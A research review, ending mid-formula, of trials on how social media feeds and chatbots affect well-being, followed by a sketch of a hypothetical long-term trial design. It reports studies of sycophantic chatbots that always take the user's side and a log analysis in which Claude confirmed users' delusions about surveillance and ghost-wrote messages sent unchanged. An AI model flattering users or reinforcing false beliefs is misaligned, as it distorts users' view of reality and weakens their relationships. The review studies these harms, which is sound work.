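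The lack of an effect on well-being is weak evidence that ranking does not affect it. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. The five rankings also differed a good deal, so averaging their effects could hide a benefit from one and a harm from another. Of the 9,386 participants, at most 3,739 answered the last survey, although the team found no sign that dropouts had distorted the comparison.

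Some of the same researchers tested a single change more closely: hiding toxic content. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. For a random group, a browser extension hid every post and comment that software rated as toxic, meaning roughly that the software predicted at least a third of readers would call it rude or disrespectful. The posts below moved up to fill the gaps.

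People whose feeds had toxic posts hidden became more anxious and depressed. Their combined score on two standard questionnaires worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Scores were still worse twelve weeks after the start. The extension hid the same proportion of posts at random for some of the control group. This had no effect on mental health, so the harm apparently came from losing toxic posts rather than from having fewer posts in their feeds.

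The most likely explanation is social, since loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations among people with filtered feeds. The harm was greater for those who saw more posts from ordinary people and fewer from celebrities or organisations, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion centres on topics more than on personal ties. Ruth can still learn what her family is arguing about from a cousin's rude post. People with filtered feeds also had a lower opinion of their own morality relative to other people's, perhaps because they saw less bad behaviour. A hedonist would have to count the loss of that comforting comparison as a harm, though many people would not think it worth protecting.

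These findings need not contradict those of Milli and co-authors, because the two studies measured different things. A hostile post can anger someone who reads it and still help that person feel part of a group over six weeks. An assessor who relied on immediate reactions to posts would miss the second effect. The findings are harder to reconcile with the larger trial by Stray and colleagues, which found no overall effect on well-being, though the ranking that targeted toxic posts in that trial moved them down instead of hiding them. The filtering study had only 664 participants, so its result needs repeating before anyone designs a feed around it. The deactivation results are compatible with the filtering result, since leaving a platform removes distractions and unflattering comparisons as well as hostile posts.

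### When effects run through a network

Each of these trials changed the feeds or access of a few hundred to several thousand volunteers, scattered across platforms with many millions of users. A company or government would usually make a change for everyone at once. The total effect could differ from the sum of the individual effects, because people respond to one another.

For example, suppose Ruth cuts her use by 2 minutes a day when all her friends cut theirs by 10, because there is less to see. If a time limit directly cuts everyone's use by 22 minutes a day, the total reduction per person is 22 + 4.4 + 0.88 + …, or 27.5 minutes. A trial that gave the limit to Ruth alone would measure only the 22 minutes. Allcott and colleagues point out that their estimate of 31% leaves out this kind of feedback, and that habit would strengthen the feedback.

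A new ranking would also change what people post. During the six-month trial, almost everyone who posted on Facebook, Reddit or X was writing for the companies' own rankings. Stray and colleagues expect polarisation would fall further if a platform adopted one of the alternative rankings, partly because creators would adapt to it. This is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever the ranking rewards, and a trial that changes the feeds of scattered users cannot test either possibility.

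For some changes, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A person whose feed hides hostile posts loses track of a quarrel that friends are still having. If the platform hid those posts from everyone, the quarrel might die down and leave people less to feel left out of, or everyone might feel lonelier.

Better evidence would come from changing access or ranking for whole groups of people who know each other. Facebook's staged opening to American colleges in 2004 and 2005 came close to this. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin reported in 2022 that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues note that this is about 40% larger than the effect they found for leaving Facebook in 2020. The difference is consistent with harm spreading among friends, but it could also arise because the early users were all students or because Facebook had no news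 feed at the time.

Parents and schools are now making changes of this kind. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only after ten families in the same grade have signed, so that no child is the only one without a phone. By May 2026 at least 37 states had laws or policies restricting phones in schools. Several recent studies comparing schools with and without such restrictions suggest that the restrictions can improve pupils' well-being or academic results. But these rules apply to phones as a whole during school hours, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of feeds, which children can still use at home.

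## Studies of chatbot use over weeks and months

A person who confides in a chatbot might otherwise have talked to a friend, a stranger or nobody, and their choice does not show which option would have helped most. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) distinguished the listener people wanted from the one they got in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*.

### Choosing an AI listener and benefiting from one

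Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant, a stranger. The team then randomly assigned them a listener, regardless of their choice. They exchanged messages for five minutes, knowing whether the listener was a human or an AI. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in another. The combined results cover 529 people who talked to an AI and 415 who talked to a human.

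Many earlier studies had found that people rate short supportive messages from AI above those from humans. Shi and colleagues found that AI had a clear advantage over humans only among people who had asked for an AI. In that group, those who got an AI rated the conversation 0.7 to 1.2 points higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wish to continue than those who got a human. People who had asked for a human but got an AI rated it about as highly as others rated a human, though they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether people had asked for an AI or a human, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies. Ratings from people who chose a chatbot are therefore a poor guide to how well it would serve everyone else.

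Afterwards, participants said which kind of listener they would choose next time. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared regardless of which listener people had first asked for. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, because a randomly assigned experience affected a later choice. People who had asked for a human but got an AI were more likely to choose an AI next time than those who had asked for a human and got one, even though on most measures they did not rate the AI above a human. If Ruth keeps taking her worries to a chatbot, it may be partly because one happened to be available the first time.

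This doesn't mean that anyone chose badly. People rated the AI's emotional support about one point higher after trying it, and finding a product better than expected is a good reason to use it again. Talking to a human changed people's choices more than talking to an AI did. The group sizes in the paper imply that about 68% of the people who talked to an AI had asked for one, so the share choosing AI rose by only 2 points in that group. Among those who talked to a human, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from people who became more willing to talk to a stranger after trying it, perhaps because strangers were less judgemental than they had feared.

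### A month of daily conversations

Because five minutes of messages cannot show whether a preference lasts, Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial's researchers randomly assigned participants to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, and to text or one of two voices. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, in a separate question, with a human, so they could say yes to both.

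| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All 981 participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The group that used a chatbot every day but stuck to non-personal topics hardly changed its preferences. Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shift when conversations turn personal. The open-ended group's results suggest that a little personal talk may be enough. Emotional support made up only about 10% of its conversations, compared with 43% in the personal group, but its preference for AI rose almost as much.

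Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial, only 1,394 completed the four weeks and 981 met the conditions for the analysis. The topic groups differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen an AI. Random assignment rarely produces such a large gap in a trial this size, so dropout or exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. The team adjusted for people's initial answers, but that may not remove every difference.

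Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, looked at other outcomes of the same trial: loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. They found no significant effect of topic or voice on any of them. Personal conversations changed whom people said they would turn to, but did not detectably change how lonely they were or how much they saw others. On this evidence, a growing preference for AI does not indicate whether people are better or worse off.

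In every group, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the extra use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether a month of conversations was better or worse than none.

An average over 981 people can also hide serious effects on a few. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the strongest emotional signals. A trial that recruits from the general population will include few such users.

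### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it again). The two usually go together, but in addiction people may want something more and more while liking it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots that behave like friends can separate wanting from liking in ordinary users.

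Researchers made five versions of the openly available model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how much they acted as if they wanted a relationship with the user. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to friendly self-disclosure, humour and signs of personal interest, then added or subtracted different amounts of it. The warmest version claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant. The study asked 2,028 British adults to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional or political topics, and 89% finished.

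In the first session, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that trained its chatbot on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot a month later.

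Attachment, however, was stronger among users of the warm versions. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and these users scored 6 points higher on average. The scores rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the warm versions, though mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, users of warm versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. In a separate study of 1,506 people, a single conversation had no such effect a month later. The effects on attachment and future use were largest with a moderately warm version. The researchers estimate that the typical commercial model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than that version, but that models have been getting warmer.

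None of this made people measurably better or worse off. The team combined standard questionnaires into an emotional score (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and a social score (loneliness and social connection). Users of the warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on the emotional score and 0.04 on the social one, which could be due to chance. The estimates were precise enough that the data are hard to reconcile with an emotional effect much larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

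The topic mattered slightly more, with people who discussed emotional topics ending with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group improved and the emotional group did not. This suggests that emotional conversations failed to help, more than that they did direct harm, but the comparison spans two studies, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them.

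Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because sorting people by two noisy trends will put some in every category by chance. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When warm versions were combined with emotional topics, there was one more for every 11 people.

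These results weaken the case for treating return visits as evidence of utility. Agarwal and colleagues expected the effect of impulse to fade and lasting demand to reflect value to the user. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' wish for future AI companionship was still higher at the end of the month, although their pleasure had faded and their well-being had not improved.

### When agreement makes other people less satisfying

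A chatbot that always takes the user's side could affect the user's relationships with people who don't. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of this question with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot, which affirmed the views of one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group used no chatbot.

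Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one said they felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They were still more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the chatbot, but by a smaller margin. They spent no less time with other people. Neither a survey of how often people saw their friends nor a satisfaction rating after each conversation would have detected these differences.

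Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the loss of satisfaction. But the researchers did not assign the size of the gap, so something else may have caused both the narrowing and the loss of satisfaction. People in the sycophantic group did not feel significantly less understood by other humans. Another possible explanation is that a flattering chatbot turns people against whoever they are quarrelling with. The team tested this with 1,099 other participants and found that one conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less,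 though repeated conversations might have a different effect.

The trial also provides only weak evidence against the possible loop in which Ruth voices an opinion, the chatbot agrees and she returns with a firmer one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, and their certainty did not grow over the three weeks. The evidence is weak because the trial's chatbots forgot each conversation before the next, while Ruth's could remember what she had said about sanding.

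In another of the team's experiments, 500 people talked briefly with all three types of chatbot, which were unlabeled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. People may therefore have good reasons for either choice, but those who choose the sycophantic chatbot for easy conversation may not expect it to affect how satisfying they find other conversations.

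### Personalisation over repeated sessions

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of giving a chatbot personal information about its user. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting advice about their relationships from a chatbot. The team at Google DeepMind randomly assigned them to a chatbot with no personal information, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. About 10% of those who started dropped out, at similar rates in all three groups.

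People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful, whether or not it had information about them. Neither kind of personalisation changed how close they felt or how much they regretted sharing information, and neither led them to accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that giving their model access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference, although it moved users slightly towards seeing the chatbot as a friend.

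After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the advice, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. The chatbot's memory cannot explain this in the memory group, because it had nothing to remember yet. The way the chatbot was instructed to personalise its replies may have put people off. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group. The number of personal details people disclosed grew faster in the memory group, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16 in the group without personalisation. People in the memory group did not report that their conversations were more intimate, so they may not have noticed how much they were sharing.

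By the end of the week, participants whose chatbot was unpersonalised or remembered earlier conversations had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot used a questionnaire profile showed no such decline, and they were 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than the unpersonalised group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations feels more like a person than one that uses a profile, and so competes with people as a source of advice.

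The paper attributes most of the changes to repeated exposure, but every participant used a chatbot, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Answering daily questions about relationships for a week might also change how people feel about asking for advice. The comparisons between kinds of personalisation do not have this weakness.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran a deactivation trial with ChatGPT users between May and July 2026, like those done with Facebook and Instagram users (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned half to stop using AI assistants for fourteen days and the rest to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistants and checked participants'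 ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

During the two weeks, loneliness among people without AI fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the group that stopped for a day, enough to move someone from the median to about the 46th percentile. They also met more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more social support (by 0.10). Their time at work did not change detectably.

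The participants used AI mainly for productivity rather than company. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent purpose, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the team collected. Zhao and colleagues think that asking an AI for practical help removes the contact that comes with asking a person. In the written answers, 7.7% of people who had stopped using AI for two weeks described turning to others for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as a recipe from a relative. Similarly, if a chatbot explains to Ruth how to reglue a joint, she gets her answer but misses a chat with her neighbour who knows about wood. A record of how well the chatbot answered would include the benefit to Ruth but not the missed chat.

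Other participants mentioned having more free time or paying closer attention in conversations. 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. The statistical analysis is consistent with more and better contact reducing loneliness, but the team did not assign contact directly.

Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, up from 0.10. The increase may not be real, because only 442 people answered this survey, including 76% of the longer-break group and 66% of the other group. The longer-break group also said they were using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in use. The lasting effect may therefore come from contacts or habits they regained during the break, more than from continuing to use AI less. The longer-break group also reported feeling more competent and more in control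 of their lives, which they had not reported when the break ended.

Neither mood nor general well-being changed significantly, but Zhao and colleagues had planned their trial to detect effects of at least 0.3. It could have missed an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook, which took nearly 20,000 participants to detect. For the same reason, even the loneliness result needs repeating in a larger sample.

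Dropout and payment add some uncertainty. By the end of the break, 14% of the fourteen-day group and 26% of the one-day group had left the trial. It would underestimate the benefit of stopping if lonelier members of the one-day group were more likely to leave, and overestimate it if less lonely members were. The team got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but could adjust only for what it had measured. People who kept to the longer break received an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the shorter one, and knew they were testing life without AI. Either the bonus or this knowledge could affect their answers. As in the Facebook trials, the result leaves out people who would have refused the payment.

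*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people who use AI more explicitly for company. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. Users who were still interacting intensively with chatbots, seeking companionship from them or confiding in them had lower well-being, and most of this difference was linked in the statistical model to spending less time with people in person.

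That pattern fits displacement, but the evidence is much weaker than a trial would provide. The team measured current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so low well-being could have led people to withdraw and talk to chatbots instead. Chatbot use at the start of the year had no significant direct link with well-being at the end, once the team adjusted for earlier well-being and later use. Nearly two thirds of the original sample were also missing from the follow-up.

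### Signs of harm in real conversations

Trials exclude or protect people in crisis, and few are large enough to detect rare harms. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team defined a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. This definition is close to the value-based accounts of welfare, but it applies to a particular situation rather than a whole life.

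A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Language models rated each relevant conversation for three kinds of risk: distorting the user's view of reality, making moral judgements for the user, and taking over decisions that depend on the user's values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed delusions about surveillance or wrote dozens of messages that the user apparently sent unchanged to a romantic partner.

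Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. The average across all uses is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who mainly asks about their marriage.

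The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message. It found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people may regret a decision later without returning to tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which people regretted what they had done got a lower share than average. Ratings were therefore of some use in detecting harm, but only when users had noticed it.

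Disempowerment potential became more common in conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, including within high-risk topics. Newer models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The data treat each conversation separately, so they cannot show whether the same people became more dependent over time. The software that scored the conversations can also be wrong. In a test, more than 95% of its scores were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can mean scoring a moderate case as severe, or the reverse.

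### Comparing the trials

The trials randomly assigned different things, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), compared a companion chatbot with word games over 21 days and found no significant overall effect on people's social health.

| Trial | What chance decided | Exposure | People |
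|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, choice experiments | AI or human listener | 5 minutes, once | 944 |
| Fang and colleagues | Topic and voice | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | 981 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | 2,028 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI | Every other day for 3 weeks | 1,364 |
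| Akbulut and colleagues | Kind of personalisation | 15 to 20 minutes a day for 5 days | 992 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion chatbot or word games | 21 days | 183 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Length of break from AI | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 625 |

Zhao and colleagues found that stopping chatbot use reduced loneliness, whereas Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues found no significant effects on social outcomes. These findings are compatible because everyone in the main comparisons of the Fang and Kirk trials talked to a chatbot, so any effect that all chatbots share would cancel out. Those two trials also prescribed short daily conversations, which may not replace asking a neighbour for help, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed an assistant that people already used in their daily lives. Guingrich and Graziano did include a group without a chatbot, but their 183 participants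 were too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy lowered people's satisfaction with other people but not the time they spent with them, while Zhao and colleagues found that people had more contact with others after they stopped using AI. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones, so if using any chatbot takes time away from other people, both groups would lose it equally. The comparison shows only what sycophancy adds to the effect of chatbot use. To judge the product as a whole, an assessor also needs the result from people who stopped using AI.

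The deactivation trial also casts doubt on the simple explanation that heavy use causes loneliness. If loneliness rose steadily with minutes of use, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but the estimated relationship between daily minutes and gains was almost zero. Daily minutes were self-reported, however, which would make a true relationship harder to detect. People with older ChatGPT accounts did gain more. Long use may have changed their routines, but early adopters may also differ from other people in ways that affect how they respond to a break.

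The results of Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues conflict more directly on whether people come to feel better understood by a chatbot over time. The feeling declined in every group in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, but grew slightly with both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. Two features of the four-week trial may explain part of the difference: half the participants discussed politics, and the questions also covered feeling connected to the chatbot. The trials also used different models. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which was far smaller than the leading systems even at the time, and a more capable model might keep people feeling understood for longer.

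Some findings depend less than others on the age of the models. Shi and colleagues planned their experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 as a check on the results with GPT-4o, and people's preference for the listener they have already tried probably does not depend on one model's style. Estimates of how quickly people tire of a warm chatbot, or how often a chatbot confirms a delusion, could change with the next release. Zhao and colleagues' trial is the closest to current use because participants gave up whatever assistants they were using in the summer of 2026. However, it cannot show which features of those assistants were responsible for the effects.

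## Turning the accounts into measurements

Since nobody can rerun Ruth's six months without the feed, an assessor can instead recruit people who resemble her in January, give some the feed and others an alternative, and compare the two groups in June. Suppose a research team plans such a trial. Its details and numbers are invented, except for the findings of named studies.

### The claim and the comparison

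"The feed improves well-being" is too vague to test, because Ruth could have had more pleasant evenings but made less progress on what she cares about. The team needs to specify a population, a comparison, a period and a standard. It decides to test whether, among adults who watch about 20 minutes of short video a day, six months with the personalised feed leaves people spending their evenings more as they want to, on reflection, than six months with the alternative. A hedonist would test a different claim, so the team also asks about mood at random moments and reports that result separately. Combining the two results in one index would mean choosing how to weight them, and therefore choosing between theories of welfare.

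The team's standard is close to "long-term user value". *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute's guide for platforms and lawmakers, defines this as outcomes that match users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations. This is a better target for engineers than engagement, but the definition doesn't specify which date's preferences count. In January Ruth aspired to finish the chair, and by June she may aspire only to relax. The team still has to choose among the eight rules for handling preferences that change, and it decides to judge the result by Ruth's preferences in both January and June.

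The team then randomly assigns participants to three groups. One keeps the personalised feed, one uses the same app with posts from followed accounts in chronological order, and one gives up the app. Comparing the first two groups tests the ranking, while comparing the first and third tests the whole product. People who give up an app often switch to another, as those who left Instagram in 2020 did. The team allows this, since Ruth could do the same, but records what replaces the feed.

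Even after random assignment, some people in the no-app group will reinstall the app, probably those who miss it most. If the team excluded them, it would be comparing all feed users with the people who found leaving easiest. It should instead compare the groups as assigned and then adjust for compliance, as the Facebook researchers did.

The trial also has to be large. As a rough rule, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations needs about 16/d² people in each group. That is about 180 people per group for an effect of 0.3, but about 4,400 for an effect of 0.06, the size found for leaving Facebook. Ruth can't replace the trial by testing only herself, with the feed in March and without it in April, because a taste or habit from March would carry over into April. That design works for treatments whose effects wear off quickly, such as a sleeping pill.

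### Recording preferences in January

Before the random draw, participants rate clips, repair shows and their own projects. They say what they hope to be doing with their evenings in June, and whether they would still want that if their interest faded. A shortened version of Edelman's interview covers what they look for when they have a free hour. The feed being tested cannot alter this record later. But they already watch 20 minutes a day, so earlier months of the feed may have shaped their answers, and only new users could provide a record free of its influence.

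Asking people about their preferences can also change those preferences. Once Ruth has told an interviewer that the chair matters to her, she may feel committed to it and go to the workshop more often. If the interview affected every group equally, the comparison would remain fair, but the interview may also make people less susceptible to the feed. The team can check by skipping the January interview for a random half of each group. Suppose the feed cuts time in the workshop by 1 evening a week among people who had no interview, and by 0.4 among those who had one. A study that interviewed everyone would then understate the feed's effect on ordinary users, who are never interviewed, by 60%. This check leaves half the participants without a January record.

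Preferences also change without a feed's influence. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people, who rated their everyday preferences on a seven-point scale over 13 weeks. At each survey they named a new experience they had planned and six preferences it might affect, and they rated those six again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences that took place or were under way, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Participants had picked preferences they thought might change, and some of the movement is probably noise, since people rarely answer the same question identically twice. Even so, an assessor who compared Ruth's ratings in January and June and blamed the feed for every difference would often be wrong.

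### Choices after a break and under new defaults

By June the logs contain thousands of choices, and the team has to decide in advance which of them count as evidence. One candidate is the choice to return after a break. To measure it, the team blocks the app for a month, unblocks it without sending a notification, and records who comes back and what they do first. Someone who searches for a particular furniture maker provides better evidence than someone who opens the app while waiting for the kettle to boil.

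The break should be long enough for habits to fade but short enough to limit how much tastes change for other reasons. In the trial that paid people to use their phones less, habits still affected use six weeks after the payments ended, so a week's break would reveal little. Failing to return is also ambiguous, because Ruth may have finished the chair. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith describes building a recommender for a job site, where it was a sign of failure if someone kept coming back every month.

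A second candidate is what people choose when the default changes. For two weeks, the team sets the app to open with clips for a random half of the feed group and with longer videos for the other half. Anyone can switch with one tap. Suppose 80% watch mainly clips when clips are the default, and 45% do so when longer videos are. If nobody picks an option just because it isn't the default, the results divide the group as follows:

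- 45% watch clips under either default.
- 20% watch longer videos under either default.
- 35% watch whatever opens first.

In the ordinary log, where clips are the default, 80% of people choose them, but 35 of those 80 percentage points show only that people did not switch, not that they prefer clips. Rystrøm's barrier to exit was an attempt to measure a similar stickiness from ratings alone, without changing what anyone was offered. The test of defaults still cannot show whether the remaining 45% had this taste before they used the feed. To find out, the team must compare them with people in the other groups who get the same two weeks of changed defaults.

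### Delayed judgements and response shift

People can judge an evening of watching clips better once they no longer feel the urge to watch the next one. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note on AI tools that help people make decisions they would endorse, suggests asking users a few days later which content seemed worthwhile. Waiting removes some of the influence of impulse, but it also gives users time to forget, and hardly anyone remembers a particular clip from a long session. The team therefore shows participants a few randomly chosen items again before asking about them.

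Another problem is that a person's standard for a rating can change over six months, which is called response shift. Ruth rates her typical evening at 6 out of 10 in both January and June, but the 6 may have meant an hour of careful work in January and an evening without boredom in June. Researchers who study quality of life in illness face the same problem when patients get sicker but report the same satisfaction.

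One partial remedy is to ask Ruth in June to rate her January evenings again, using the standard she has now. Another is to show her written descriptions of possible evenings in January, including one with 70 minutes of clips and no work on the chair, and have her rate them before any of it happens. Her answers might look like this:

| | Typical January evening | Typical June evening |
|---|---|---|
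| Rated in January | 6 | 3 (from a description) |
| Rated in June | 4 (from memory) | 6 |

Ruth's raw answers show no change. Her evenings improved by 2 points under June's standard and got worse by 3 under January's. Both corrections could be inaccurate, because Ruth may misremember January in a way that makes the present look better, and she could not know in January how a June evening would feel. Even with perfect memory and foresight, the two rows could disagree because they apply different standards. Correcting for response shift therefore requires someone to choose which standard to apply throughout.

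To tell whether Ruth now uses the numbers differently or values different things, the team can have her rate an evening that has nothing to do with the feed, such as a dinner with a dull colleague, at both dates. If she rates the dinner 2 points higher in June as well, her whole scale has probably moved, and the team should correct for that. If only her rating of the evening with clips has risen, her taste has changed, and a correction would remove the effect the team wants to study. This test assumes that her view of dull dinners has stayed the same.

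With random assignment, if everyone becomes easier to please in summer or tires of the survey, the shift cancels out when the team compares groups, but a shift that the feed itself causes remains in the comparison.

### People who leave and people hidden by the average

Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Everyone in the no-app group answers the June survey, and their average satisfaction is 6. In the feed group, 800 people answer with an average of 6.4, and 200 have stopped responding. The feed seems to have raised satisfaction by 0.4 points. But if the missing 200 would have averaged 4, the feed group's true average would be 5.92, and the feed would have lowered satisfaction slightly.

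Without assumptions about the missing people, the team knows only that the true average lies between 5.32 (if all of them would have answered 1) and 7.12 (if all would have answered 10). It can narrow this range considerably by picking 50 of the 200 at random and trying hard to reach them by phone, with a good payment. If all 50 reply, their average is a fair estimate for the 200. For the same reason, the team needs to follow people who quit the app but not the study. These people disappear from a company's own data, and Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, note that short experiments include too many very active users and can miss inactive ones altogether.

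An average can also hide harm when everyone answers. If 90% of people gain 0.2 points and 10% lose 1.5, the average is a gain of 0.03. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that platforms measure long-term value separately for demographic groups and for the heaviest users, such as the top 1% or 10%. The team has to define heavy users by their minutes in January, because the feed affects their minutes afterwards. It must also name its groups in advance. If the feed had no effect and the team ran 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "affected" group.

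### The decision rule

Before looking at any results, the team publishes what it will conclude from each possible outcome. It will call the feed beneficial if people's evenings are better with it by both January's and June's standards, and if the team can rule out a loss of more than 0.1 standard deviations in each group it has named. It will call the feed harmful if evenings are worse by both standards. If the results differ between the two standards, it will report a disputed change rather than average them.

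If the feed passed whenever the trial found no statistically significant harm, a company could get a pass by running a small trial, which would rarely find anything. Requiring the team to rule out a harm makes it responsible for showing that the harm is absent, but this is expensive. Ruling out a loss of 0.1 takes roughly 1,600 people per arm. If the vulnerable group makes up a tenth of users, an ordinary sample would need 16,000 people per arm to include that many of them. Recruiting extra people from that group is cheaper, provided that the team can identify them in January.

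### Predicting June from February

Few companies will wait six months to evaluate each change to a ranking. According to Sigerson and colleagues' report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, typical experiments last between 3 days and 3 months, and large platforms run at least 10,000 a year. To estimate later effects, some companies use a surrogate index, which predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and its assumptions.

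In the simplest version, the team takes earlier users whom it followed until June and fits a formula to their data:

predicted June satisfaction = 2 + 0.5 × session rating + 0.4 × planned evenings per week

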